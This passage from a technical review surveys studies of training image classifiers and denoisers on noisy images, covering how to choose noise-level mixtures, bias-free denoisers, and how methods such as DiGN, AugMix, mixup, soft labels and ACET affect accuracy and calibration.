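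Training on only independent noise or only correlated noise helped only with that kind. This may be because averaging over neighbouring pixels removes independent noise but leaves the cloudy patches of correlated noise, so learning to average would not help with both. Consistent with this, the trained network's response to a picture became steadily less sensitive to independent noise from layer to layer, while its sensitivity to correlated noise hardly changed.

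This account predicts that training on one kind of independent noise helps with other kinds, and Jang and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise helped with salt-and-pepper noise. That conflicts with the 2018 result for uniform and salt-and-pepper noise. Jang and colleagues started from trained networks and mixed clean with noisy pictures, while the 2018 study trained from scratch on one distortion at a time and used reduced-contrast images for uniform noise. Neither study isolates which difference matters. The two networks trained on eight conditions are harder to explain, because they failed despite varied training.

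Training on artificial noise also helped somewhat with real weather. Jang and colleagues collected 102 clear photographs of vehicles and 102 taken in conditions such as rain, snow or fog. A VGG-19 trained on both kinds of noise matched an ordinary one on the clear photographs and did better on the others, mainly where people had rated the disturbance as moderate or strong. In a commentary on the study, *Noise increases the correspondence between artificial and human vision*, Thompson (2021) considers two kinds of noise too few to settle how well networks generalise. That seems right, particularly as the vehicle test is small.

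In the 2025 study, Jang and Tong trained people and networks on noisy pictures of either animals or objects, then tested them on new pictures of both. People improved only on the group they had practised. Networks that had trained only on clean photographs before the experiment improved on both groups, but more on the practised one. Networks that had already trained on moderate noise improved only on the practised group, like people. In VGG-19, one of the six networks, the gains for the unpractised group appeared in the early and middle layers and shrank or disappeared in the last ones.

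Noise training therefore does more than add a general noise filter. The noisy images used to fine-tune a classifier should include examples of every class, because robustness learned on dogs may not extend to cars. All six networks in this study were convolutional and trained on ImageNet, so it is unclear whether the same holds for models such as CLIP, which learn from much larger collections of images and text.

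Jang and Tong also qualify the claim that networks surpass people. After training on 800 noisy pictures, their networks tolerated more noise than people who had not practised, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once people had practised on the same pictures.

### Choosing the mixture for a denoiser

Researchers have studied the choice of training levels most directly for denoisers. A denoiser trained at one noise level σ works best at that level. At other levels it leaves noise behind or blurs the image. The usual remedy is to draw σ uniformly from the whole range during training. Gnansambandam and Chan (2020) showed in *One Size Fits All* that this favours the noisiest images.

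Training across all noise levels concentrates on the noisy end because the errors there are larger. Specialised denoisers were trained for ten bands of σ between 0 and 100, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The best denoiser's mean squared error in the noisiest band was about 26 times that in the cleanest, so a 1% improvement at the noisy end lowers the total loss as much as a 26% improvement at the clean end.

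A case with one number makes the trade-off explicit. Let the clean signal have variance 100, and let the denoiser multiply its noisy input by a constant a. The best constant is 0.96 at σ = 2 and 0.50 at σ = 10. With equal numbers of examples at the two levels, training settles on

$$a = \frac{100}{100 + \tfrac12(2^2 + 10^2)} = 0.66$$

The mean squared error is then 9.6 above the best possible at σ = 2 and 5.0 above it at σ = 10. If 58% of the examples have σ = 2, training gives a = 0.69 and both gaps are 7.5. This lowers the worst gap but raises the average slightly, from 7.3.

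Gnansambandam and Chan state the general problem as a minimax problem, which means making the worst case as good as possible:

$$\min_f\; \max_\sigma\; \big[R(f\mid\sigma) - R(f_\sigma\mid\sigma)\big]$$

R(f | σ) is the error of the common denoiser f at level σ, and f_σ is the denoiser specialised for that level. Comparing each level with its own specialist matters, because otherwise the noisiest level would always count as the worst. They solve the problem by dual ascent, which alternates between training the denoiser and adjusting the mixture:

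1. Train a specialised denoiser for each band of σ and record its error.
2. Train one common denoiser on the current mixture of levels.
3. Measure the gap between the common denoiser and the specialist in each band.
4. Add to each band's weight in proportion to its gap, and rescale the weights to sum to 1.
5. Return to step 2 with the new mixture.

A second version minimises the average error but sets a limit on the gap at every level. It starts from the levels expected in use and gives extra weight only where the gap exceeds the limit. Both versions provably converge if the set of possible denoisers is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two of them also belongs to the set. Neural networks of a fixed design generally don't form a convex set, so for them the method solves a relaxed form of the problem.

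They tested it on DnCNN, a 20-layer denoiser. The table gives the shortfall from the specialists in decibels of peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of error on which 3 dB is a factor of two.

| Mixture | Share of examples at σ below 10 | Gap at 0–10 | Gap at 40–50 | Gap at 90–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Gap limited to 0.4 dB | 33% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
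| Smallest worst gap | 81% | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The denoiser trained on the uniform mixture did 0.80 dB worse at the clean end, which is about 20% more squared error. Removing most of that gap required using four fifths of all the training examples at that end, but results on the noisiest images became only slightly worse. Gnansambandam and Chan explain that denoisers can learn to remove heavy noise well from few examples. For σ up to 50, they suggest a rule of thumb that puts 70% of examples below 10 and 2% above 40. It gave fairly even results for three different denoisers.

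Classifiers probably have the same imbalance, since heavily noised images also produce most of the cross-entropy loss. Keeping half of each batch clean, as Rusak and colleagues did, is a rough way to correct it.

An even gap is unnecessary if the test levels follow a known distribution and only the average error matters. Gnansambandam and Chan prove that the best training mixture is then that same distribution. In the digit experiments, the test levels were spread evenly from 0 to 1, so drawing the training levels the same way should give an average loss at least as low as always training at 0.65, provided that training finds the best network in both cases. Accuracy may not follow the loss exactly, so the comparison would still be worth running.

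### Several kinds of noise in one denoiser

Images from real cameras contain several kinds of noise. *A Scalable Training Strategy for Blind Multi-Distribution Noise Removal* (Zhang, Kulshrestha and Metzler, 2023) extended the method to Gaussian noise, Poisson noise and speckle, a grainy pattern that laser light produces. With ten strengths of each, there are 1,000 combinations, and each would need its own specialist. Training one specialist took six to eight hours on a graphics processor.

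They noticed that the specialists' performance varies smoothly with the noise settings, so they trained only 18 specialists and estimated the performance of the rest by fitting a quadratic function to the results. The whole procedure took 139 hours, compared with an estimated 7,000 or more for the full grid and 7.5 for a uniform mixture. The results below are peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels, where higher is better.

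| Strength of all three noises | Specialist | Uniform mixture | Adapted mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 34.7 | 29.3 | 33.4 |
| Highest | 21.0 | 20.8 | 20.0 |

The denoiser trained on the uniform mixture did far worse on nearly clean images with three kinds of noise than with one, probably because few random combinations are weak in all three. Training on the adapted mixture recovered most of this loss, but the result was 0.8 dB worse under the heaviest noise. In a test on photographs of five laser-lit scenes, the uniformly trained denoiser made some of the cleaner pictures worse. The denoiser trained on the adapted mixture improved every picture, though it did less well than the uniformly trained one on the noisiest.

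The performance of the common denoisers also varied smoothly with the noise settings, which suggests that a noise level between two training levels is unlikely to cause a sudden failure. These tests do not show how the denoisers perform on noise outside the trained ranges.

### Removing the additive constants

Changing a network's design can help at noise levels outside the training range. In *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, Mohan, Kadkhodaie and colleagues (2019) removed the biases (the constants that each layer adds) from denoisers. According to Zhang and colleagues, this makes denoisers considerably less sensitive to the noise level.

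A simple denoiser shows why constant biases are a problem when the noise level changes. It sets every value between −0.3 and 0.3 to zero and moves all other values 0.3 closer to zero, which two ReLUs with biases of −0.3 can do. At σ = 0.1 the threshold is three standard deviations, so in an empty part of the image only 0.3% of the noisy values get through. At σ = 0.5, 55% do. A network without biases cannot store a fixed threshold. It has to compute one from the image, for example as a multiple of the average size of the surrounding values, so the threshold rises with the noise.

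More generally, a ReLU network f without biases satisfies

$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x) \quad \text{for every } \alpha \ge 0$$

because each layer passes on a change of scale unchanged. Now take a clean picture s with noise at σ = 0.5. It equals five times a fainter picture, s/5, with noise at σ = 0.1. If the network can denoise the faint picture at σ = 0.1, it can denoise the original at σ = 0.5 equally well relative to its scale. The unfamiliar noise level has become an unfamiliar contrast. Ordinary photographs contain many faint patches, so a network is more likely to have learned how to handle low contrast, though the equation doesn't guarantee it.

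*Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) builds on the same argument and removes the biases from every part of a newer, compact design. But removing biases does not replace a careful choice of training mixture. All the denoisers that Zhang and colleagues trained were already bias-free, and the uniform mixture still fell 5.4 dB short at the clean end of the noise range.

The benefit of removing biases from a classifier would be mixed. Without biases, doubling the brightness values of an image doubles the logits. The prediction stays the same, but confidence rises without any new evidence about the class.

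### Deciding what to mix

If the noise always has the same known level, a network trained at that level is hard to improve on. Training on a mixture of levels is worthwhile when the level varies within a known range. A single network can then perform nearly as well across that range as a set of networks each trained at one level, especially if the mixture gives extra weight to clean and nearly clean images. Good evidence supports this benefit for both denoisers and classifiers, though there are fewer direct comparisons for classifiers.

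A wrong guess about the noise range hurts accuracy. When Gnansambandam and Chan trained a denoiser only for σ between 30 and 50, it did badly on much cleaner images. When they started from the same guess but limited the gap over the whole range, the denoiser did somewhat worse between 30 and 50 but avoided the large losses elsewhere. A wide range is therefore safer when the noise level is uncertain.

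Training on several noise levels does not reliably prepare a classifier for other kinds of corruption. Geirhos's networks trained on many strengths of each distortion but still failed on an unfamiliar noise. On ImageNet-C, a single strong level did better than five weaker ones on blur, weather and digital corruptions. A classifier that must handle these corruptions also needs other kinds of change in its training images.

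## Image classifiers and calibration after noise training

Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that calibration gets worse on corrupted images. Training with noise can prevent much of this decline on small images, but mostly by raising accuracy. Confidence on noisy images stays high and may increase.

Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis found that a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images classified 94.3% of clean test images correctly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 3.3 percentage points. On images with shot, impulse and speckle noise at five severities, its accuracy was 60.3% and its ECE was 29.3 points. They left Gaussian noise out of these and all their other noise results below because their own method trains on it.

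### The DiGN loss

Their method, DiGN (short for Diverse Gaussian Noise), adds a consistency term to the cross-entropy on clean images:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \lambda\; \mathbb{E}_{\sigma \sim U(0,\sigma_{\max})}\; \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\; D\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here p_θ is the list of class probabilities, and D(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two lists are identical. On CIFAR-10, σ_max and the weight λ are both 0.2, and each image gets three noisy copies per training step.

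Suppose a two-class network gives a clean picture of a coat a probability of 0.95 for "coat" and gives a noisy copy 0.60. The divergence is 0.33, so the second term adds 0.067 to the loss, more than the 0.051 from the clean picture. The second term is zero if the noisy copy also gets 0.95. The label affects the prediction on the noisy copy only through the prediction on the clean one, so training favors keeping confidence unchanged under noise.

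However, a network can't always give a noisy picture the same prediction as the clean one. If a noisy picture is equally likely to have come from a coat or a shirt, and the network is certain about both clean pictures, the best prediction on the noisy one is 0.5 for each. The term favours the average of the clean predictions over all the pictures that could have produced the noisy one, so strong noise that hides the class should still lower confidence. At σ = 0.2, a network can recognise most training images through the noise, and for those images the best prediction is the same as without noise.

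Lowering the confidence on the clean image would also reduce the divergence, but this hardly happens with λ = 0.2. If the confidence on the noisy copy stayed at 0.60, the total loss would be lowest with a confidence of 0.996 on the clean image. With λ = 6, that confidence would be 0.66.

An older method, TRADES, seems to have had a similar effect. Its loss has the same form, but it replaces the random noise with the small change to the image that most alters the prediction. In the same tests, the TRADES network had about 67% confidence and 84% accuracy on clean images, and 63% confidence and 78% accuracy on noisy ones. A strong enough consistency penalty can therefore make a network underconfident, rather than overconfident, on both clean and noisy images.

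Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis also prove a bound on how far noise can change the probability of the correct class. The bound tightens as the loss gets flatter around an image, which the consistency term encourages. But it contains a factor of 2^d, where d is the number of values in the image. For CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, it gives no information about changes smaller than about 7,000 times the typical change. Their measurements are more convincing. On CIFAR-10 validation images with random perturbations of increasing size, the DiGN network stayed accurate under much larger perturbations than the ordinary network did, and its loss had smaller gradients and less curvature.

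### Accuracy and calibration under noise

The clearest results are for DenseNet-121, an image classifier in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers. For CIFAR-10, the table gives accuracy in percent and RMS calibration error in percentage points.

| Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noise | RMS error, clean | RMS error, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9 | 59.5 | 6.3 | 32.6 |
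| AugMix | 94.6 | 82.4 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| DiGN | 93.0 | 90.0 | 5.9 | 6.5 |
| DiGN and AugMix | 94.4 | 90.9 | 4.8 | 2.5 |

DiGN cut the calibration error under noise by four fifths and lowered accuracy on clean images by about one point. AugMix had the same calibration error, but its accuracy was almost eight points lower. Adding AugMix to DiGN raised accuracy under noise by 0.9 points and reduced the calibration error by more than half. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine calibration, and the two methods appear to affect confidence differently.

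Whether DiGN or AugMix is better calibrated under noise also depends on the network. On CIFAR-100, DiGN was more accurate under noise than AugMix with both DenseNet-121 and a wide version of ResNet-18. Its calibration error was almost twice AugMix's with DenseNet (14.1 against 7.8 points) but a fifth of AugMix's with the wide network (4.1 against 20.8). Adding AugMix to DiGN on the wide network raised the calibration error under noise from 4.1 to 8.9 points. Anyone who needs calibrated probabilities would have to measure calibration on the network they use.

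These figures may make the methods look slightly better than they are, because Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis kept the version of each network that was most accurate on the clean test images and chose DiGN's settings for high accuracy on the noise corruptions. This can't explain a difference of 30 points, but it makes differences of one or two points harder to interpret.

### Did confidence fall, or did accuracy rise?

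A calibration error can shrink because confidence falls or because accuracy rises. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis do not separate these causes or report mean confidence, but for ResNet-18 they give both the ECE and the overconfidence error (OE), which together limit what the mean confidence could be.

The OE counts only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy, and multiplies each excess by the bin's confidence. Confidence is at most 1, so the total overconfidence must be at least as large as the OE. The rest of the ECE, at most ECE − OE, is underconfidence. The calibration gap is overconfidence minus underconfidence, so

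$$2\,\text{OE} - \text{ECE} \;\le\; \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy} \;\le\; \text{ECE}$$

For the ordinary ResNet-18 under noise, the OE is 26.3 points and the ECE is 29.3, so mean confidence exceeds accuracy by between 23.3 and 29.3 points. Accuracy is 60.3%, which puts mean confidence between about 84% and 90%. The same calculation gives the other ranges in the table, all for CIFAR-10.

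| Training | Accuracy, clean | Confidence, clean | Accuracy, noise | Confidence, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.3% | 97–98% | 60.3% | 84–90% |
| Noise at σ = 0.1, averaged predictions | 90.4% | 94–95% | 85.2% | 91–93% |
| Noise with σ from 0 to 0.2 | 91.6% | 95–96% | 89.9% | 93–95% |
| DiGN | 93.6% | 96–97% | 90.9% | 94–95% |

Noise lowered the ordinary network's confidence by 7 to 14 points, but its accuracy fell by 34. The DiGN network lost 1 to 3 points of confidence and 2.7 points of accuracy. Under noise, the DiGN network was 31 points more accurate than the ordinary network and at least 4 points more confident. Calibration improved entirely because accuracy rose, since the higher confidence alone would have made the overconfidence worse.

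The pattern is the same on CIFAR-100, although the limits on mean confidence are wider. Mean confidence under noise was between 43% and 62% after ordinary training and between 72% and 76% after DiGN, while accuracy rose from 31% to 68%.

The DiGN network's nearly flat confidence on CIFAR-10 was mostly justified. The network was still overconfident by three to four points under noise, about as much as on clean images. But its confidence is a weaker sign of noise than the ordinary network's.

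These averages combine three kinds of noise and five severities, so errors of opposite sign at mild and strong noise could still cancel out.

### Plain mixed-noise training

The third row of the table is the most direct evidence on mixed-noise training. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis removed the consistency term and trained with the ordinary loss on noisy images, drawing σ uniformly between 0 and 0.2. This is exactly the mixed-noise objective from the beginning of the report.

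Training on mixed noise produced nearly all of the improvement in calibration under noise. On CIFAR-10, the ECE under noise fell from 29.3 points with ordinary training to 5.0 with mixed noise, and adding the consistency term lowered it only to 3.9. On CIFAR-100, the three values were 31.5, 10.8 and 7.8. The consistency term helped more on clean images, where it recovered two points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and five on CIFAR-100. One likely reason is that DiGN computes the cross-entropy on the clean image, whereas plain mixed-noise training rarely trains the network on images without noise.

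Mean confidence under noise was almost the same with and without the consistency term, even though the term explicitly rewards steady confidence. This is probably because plain mixed-noise training leaves the labels unchanged, which also raises confidence as long as the network can recognise the picture.

The form of the consistency term mattered a little. Replacing the standard version with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of difference, raised the RMS error under noise on CIFAR-10 from 5.6 to 7.5 points and lowered accuracy. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis also varied λ, but report only accuracy for those runs. With one noisy copy per image, accuracy under noise rose from 87.5% at λ = 0.02 to 90.2% at λ = 0.2. Whether a larger λ also flattens confidence remains untested.

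### One level against many

The second row of the table is the closest to a single-level comparison. It comes from random self-ensemble, a method that trains at σ = 0.1. The mixture from 0 to 0.2 has a root-mean-square σ of 0.115, so both used noise of similar overall strength in training.

Training on a mixture of noise levels gave a lower expected calibration error (ECE) under noise than training on a single level, with 5.0 points compared with 7.5 on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 compared with 15.6 on CIFAR-100. It also gave higher accuracy on both clean and noisy images.

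Random self-ensemble also adds noise after training, so this is not a fair test of one level against many. It averages the predictions for ten copies of each test image, adding fresh noise at σ = 0.1 to each copy. A test image that already has Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1 therefore reaches the network with noise at √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14, which is above the training level. The extra noise probably reduces accuracy, while averaging usually lowers confidence, so the net effect on calibration is hard to predict. Training a network at σ = 0.115 and testing it without extra noise would answer the question with little additional work.

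### Where accuracy did not catch up

If noise training improves calibration mainly by raising accuracy, the benefit should be smaller where accuracy stays low. The results on larger images and on other corruptions are consistent with this.

On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images, DiGN raised accuracy under noise from 24.5% to 39.5%, still far below its 56.0% on clean images. The RMS calibration error under noise fell from 28.9 to 15.5 points but remained well above the 9.7 points on clean images.

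The test closest to ordinary photographs used ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes at 224 by 224 pixels. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis had to change the training method to keep accuracy high. They used a σ_max of 1.2 but added noise to only 20% of the pixels. Accuracy under noise was 50.8%, and the RMS error was 32.4 points, compared with 37.7 after ordinary training. At that accuracy, an error of 32 points almost certainly means the network was badly overconfident. The changed method prevents a direct comparison with CIFAR-10, but the result suggests that the gains there may not carry over to full-sized photographs.

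If the 18 corruption types in the CIFAR-10 test are weighted equally, DiGN raised the ResNet-18's accuracy on the 15 blur, weather and digital types from about 81% to 85% and reduced its RMS calibration error from about 14 to 10 points. AugMix reduced that error to about 2 points. Training with Gaussian noise therefore leaves a network noticeably overconfident on other kinds of corruption, even when it is well calibrated on noise.

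### Weak Gaussian noise compared with other methods

Ferianc and colleagues compared Gaussian input noise with many other kinds of training noise and found that it hardly improved calibration. They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, three times with each method. The shifted test sets contained 19 kinds of corruption at five severities. The table gives the ECE in percentage points.

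| Training noise | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, shifted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, shifted | TinyImageNet, clean | TinyImageNet, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 16.4 | 5.8 | 7.4 | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Gaussian, on the input | 4.2 | 16.7 | 5.4 | 7.7 | 16.0 | 10.2 |
| Random crops and flips | 1.9 | 15.9 | 4.8 | 13.3 | 6.5 | 11.5 |
| Dropout | 4.5 | 18.9 | 5.5 | 8.6 | 10.3 | 20.1 |
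| AugMix | 1.2 | 6.3 | 4.4 | 11.4 | 4.9 | 15.8 |

The Gaussian noise was probably much weaker than in the DiGN experiments, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. An automatic search chose one σ for each data set, between 0.0001 and 0.1 on a logarithmic scale, so half of the range lay below about 0.003. The search could also choose how often to apply the noise. It selected settings by their log-likelihood on clean validation images, which doesn't measure how well a network handles corrupted ones. Accuracy on the shifted images hardly changed either, with an error rate on CIFAR-10 of 32.3% without noise and 32.0% with it.

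The study shows that Gaussian noise tuned for clean images doesn't improve calibration on corrupted ones. It doesn't test strong noise or a mixture of levels. Gaussian input noise was more useful for tabular regression, where Ferianc and colleagues list it among the best methods on shifted data.

AugMix greatly improved calibration on shifted CIFAR-10 images but made it worse on the other two data sets, even though it improved accuracy on all three. On shifted TinyImageNet images, for example, it cut the error rate from 75.7% to 61.6% but raised the ECE from 10.1 to 15.8 points.

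The results for the network trained without noise suggest why. On TinyImageNet it was better calibrated on corrupted images than on clean ones, although its accuracy fell from 46% to 24%. It was probably underconfident on clean images, in which case the drop in accuracy brought accuracy closer to confidence, and the lower ECE on corrupted images was partly luck. Label smoothing usually lowers confidence, and it raised the clean ECE from 16.4 to 29.5 points, which also suggests underconfidence. A network that corrects this underconfidence on clean images can easily become overconfident when corruption lowers its accuracy.

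The negative log-likelihood, which reflects both accuracy and calibration, was lower with AugMix on all three shifted sets, falling from 3.90 to 3.14 on TinyImageNet. Someone choosing a model by ECE alone would have rejected AugMix, even though it gave better probabilities.

Choosing a method by its calibration on clean images is also risky, because it may be poorly calibrated on noisy ones. Ferianc and colleagues ranked the methods on clean and on shifted data and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Across the four image data sets in this comparison, tau averaged 0.86 for error rates but 0.50 for ECE. On TinyImageNet, it was 0.12 for ECE.

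### Mixup and images of pure noise

In *On Mixup Training*, Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) measured how confident networks were on images of pure noise after training with mixup. Mixup blends pairs of training images and blends their labels in the same proportions, so a picture made of 70% coat and 30% shirt gets the label 0.7 coat and 0.3 shirt. The training images contain no added Gaussian noise.

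VGG-16 networks were trained on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and then tested on Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the training images. A second test used ImageNet photographs of classes that were not in the training set. The table gives the AUROC for using confidence to separate ordinary test images from unfamiliar ones.

| Method | Unseen classes | Gaussian noise |
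|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Mixup | 0.83 | 0.96 |

Mixup separated real photographs from noise almost perfectly and was only slightly better than ordinary training on unseen classes.

Temperature scaling did little better than guessing at telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Thulasidasan and colleagues explain that it lowers confidence on both. That can't be the whole explanation, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, but temperature scaling can change that order when there are more than two classes. For example, if one image has logits of 6 and 4, with all the others far below, and another has one logit of 6 and nine of 0, their confidences are 0.88 and 0.98. Halving the logits changes these to 0.73 and 0.69, so the first image now has the higher confidence.

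Thulasidasan and colleagues also measured accuracy and confidence as they added more noise to STL-10 images, moving them farther and farther in random directions. The ordinary network's confidence first fell and then rose quickly, even though its accuracy was dropping towards 10%, the level of guessing. This resembles the two theoretical patterns in sequence, with a drift towards low confidence at moderate distances and growing logits farther out. A confidence threshold would therefore reject moderately noisy images but accept some of the noisiest.

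With mixup, confidence and accuracy both declined gradually. At the largest perturbation, where the ordinary network did no better than chance, the mixup network was still right about 25% of the time. The network with temperature scaling was underconfident, unlike the ordinary network, whose confidence rose at large perturbations. Its confidence dropped sharply after changes so small that the picture was still clear, which would lead a user to discard many correct predictions.

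Ferianc and colleagues also tested mixup, which reduced the ECE on shifted CIFAR-10 images from 16.4 to 7.3 points. Accuracy rose only from 68% to 72%. If the ordinary network was overconfident throughout, which is likely at that ECE, about five points of the improvement must have come from lower confidence. DiGN, in contrast, raised confidence under noise. Mixup's softened labels seem to be the main reason it improved calibration, because mixing images without mixing their labels did not improve it in the same way.

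The experiments on pure noise cover one architecture and two kinds of unfamiliar data, and the networks had not trained on noisy images. So the experiments can't show whether mixup would still produce low confidence on pure noise in a network that had learned to classify images at many values of σ. That combination is worth testing because DiGN and mixup appear to improve calibration in different ways.

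### Noise inside the network

Two studies from 2026 report that random changes inside the network improve calibration. Neither study adds this noise to the photographs, so they are evidence about alternatives to mixed-noise training, not about its effects.

In *Variational Kernel Design for Internal Noise*, Liu (2026) multiplies the values in a late layer by a positive random field that varies smoothly across space and averages 1. Suppose two regions of an image provide evidence of strength 4 and 1. If the logarithms of their multipliers vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, the order of the two regions reverses about once in 2,000 draws. Dropout at a rate of 10% erases the stronger region while keeping the weaker one in 9% of draws. Liu argues that the smooth multipliers suit late layers better because they mostly preserve which regions matter.

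Internal noise improved calibration on clean ImageNet images. On seven of the ImageNet-C corruptions, it improved ECE and log-likelihood, while accuracy remained competitive with other methods. Since accuracy changed little, most of the improvement presumably came from more suitable confidence. If so, internal noise works more like mixup than like DiGN. However, an average over seven corruptions is weak evidence of how confidence changes with σ.

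*Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner, 2026) makes the activation functions random. In its image classifiers, each unit switches at random between the network's usual function and a smoother one, SiLU, during and after training. The network processes each image five times and averages the probabilities, much as in Monte Carlo dropout, but without dropping any values.

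On clean CIFAR-10 images, this gave an ECE of 0.9 points, the same as an ensemble of five networks and slightly below the 1.1 points of Monte Carlo dropout. These differences are too small to matter, because with 10,000 test images and an accuracy near 95%, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.7 points by chance. Averaging had a clearer effect, since a single pass gave 2.6 points. On the harder MiniImageNet, the ECE was 3.1 points, compared with 3.9 for the ensemble, but the ensemble was 3.6 percentage points more accurate.

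The method also detected unfamiliar images well. When trained on CIFAR-10, it detected images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.92 for the ensemble and 0.84 for Monte Carlo dropout. House numbers belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes, so this test doesn't show whether disagreement between passes grows at the right rate on noisy photographs of known classes.

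## Experiments that try to make confidence follow noise

A classifier can stay confident on noisy inputs because of its training labels, the way it extrapolates, or a confidence scale fitted to clean data, or because it doesn't use the noise level σ it is given. Each explanation suggests a different remedy, so whether a remedy works is evidence about the cause.

### Softening the labels

Mixed-noise training keeps the full label even when noise hides the object, so a network that memorises a limited training set can become overconfident. Softening the labels as the noise increases should counteract this.

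Liu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification*, tested the idea mainly on cropped pictures. For the small CIFAR pictures, the method works as follows:

1. Shift the picture by random horizontal and vertical distances with a standard deviation of 0.3 times its width, and fill the gap with zeros.
2. Calculate v, the share of the original picture that is still visible.
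3. Give the correct class the probability p below, and divide the rest equally among the other classes.
4. Multiply the picture's loss by p as well, so that badly damaged pictures count for less.

$$p = 1 - (1 - p_{\min})(1 - v)^k$$

Here p_min is the chance of guessing correctly, and k sets the shape of the curve. Liu and colleagues chose k = 2, which roughly matches how human recognition declines as more of an object is hidden.

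When a 32 × 32 CIFAR-100 picture is shifted by 16 pixels in one direction and 8 in the other, 16 × 24 = 384 of its 1,024 pixels stay visible. So v = 0.375, and the correct class gets p = 1 − 0.99 × 0.625² = 0.61, while each of the other 99 classes gets about 0.004. A shift of 4 pixels in both directions would give p = 0.95, and a blank picture would give p = 0.01.

On ImageNet, this lowered a ResNet-50's ECE from 5.1 to 3.2 percentage points. On ImageNet-V2, a newer and harder test set with the same classes, ECE fell from 9.9 to 3.2 points, while accuracy rose by only 1.7 points. If the ordinary network was overconfident at every confidence level, the network trained with softened labels must have had a mean confidence about five points lower, or more. Softened labels therefore seem to work mainly by lowering confidence, as mixup does.

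They add almost no computation. The main difficulty is choosing the curve. *SAFLEX* (2024) argues that each new kind of damage needs its own measure of strength and its own curve, and it learns the soft labels and weights instead. Liu and colleagues note that one curve cannot suit every class, since a few stripes identify a tiger but a small part of a cloak could belong to almost any garment.

One of their experiments directly tests mixed-noise training with hard and soft labels. They added Gaussian noise of varying strength to CIFAR-100 pictures and trained a ResNet-18. The error rate was 20.8% without noise, 20.7% with noise and hard labels, and 19.2% with noise and soft labels. They report no calibration results for these networks. Ordinary label smoothing, which softens every label equally, gave 19.5%, so the improvement may have little to do with matching the label to the noise. The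 noise was probably also very weak. If the stated settings are standard deviations, σ averaged about 0.008, far too little to hide an object.

Too much softening can also make a network underconfident. In the earlier two-class example at σ = 1, hard labels already lead to the right confidence if the network doesn't memorise. Softening the labels to 0.84, the accuracy at that noise level, lowers the best output at x = 0.5 from 0.73 to 0.66. Mean confidence drops to 0.73, while accuracy stays at 0.84. The right amount of softening depends on how much the network memorises, so it has to be tuned on held-out noisy pictures.

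### Low confidence on images of pure noise

If the fault lies in extrapolation, training should be able to lower confidence far from the data. Hein and colleagues tried this by filling half of every batch with images of blurred noise that contain no object. The simpler version, CEDA, adds a penalty on the network's highest log-probability for each noise image. The stronger version, ACET, first searches near the noise image for the picture that makes the network most confident:

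$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\max_{\|u-z\|_\infty \le 0.3}\; \ln \max_c\, p_c(u)\Big]$$

Here z is a noise image and u is a version of it in which no pixel has changed by more than 0.3. With ten classes, the second term has its minimum, ln 0.1 = −2.30, when all the probabilities are equal. Unlike CEDA, ACET requires a search, which takes 40 gradient steps per noise image, so it uses about as much computation as adversarial training.

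The table gives mean confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise made as in training | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Photographs of classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |

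Neither CEDA nor ACET raised the error rate on CIFAR-10. Both gave the ideal confidence of 0.1 on the familiar kind of noise, but CEDA failed when the noise was altered to fool the network. With ACET, confidence was also low in the area around the noise images.

Among unfamiliar images, ACET sharply lowered confidence on house numbers but did not change it on CIFAR-100 or classroom photographs. Hein and colleagues suggest that confidence is harder to lower on images whose structure resembles the training data. Consistent with this, a network trained on house numbers had a confidence of 0.148 on classroom photographs after ACET, compared with 0.722 after ordinary training.

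With ACET, random pixels also had to be scaled up more to reach 99.9% confidence. For CIFAR-10, the median factor rose from 8 to 45. The theorem about ReLU networks still holds, but high confidence begins farther from the data. When the scaled images were clipped to valid brightness values, ACET reduced the share with confidence above 95% from 99.9% to 3.4%. For the network trained on house numbers, the share was still 50% with ACET.

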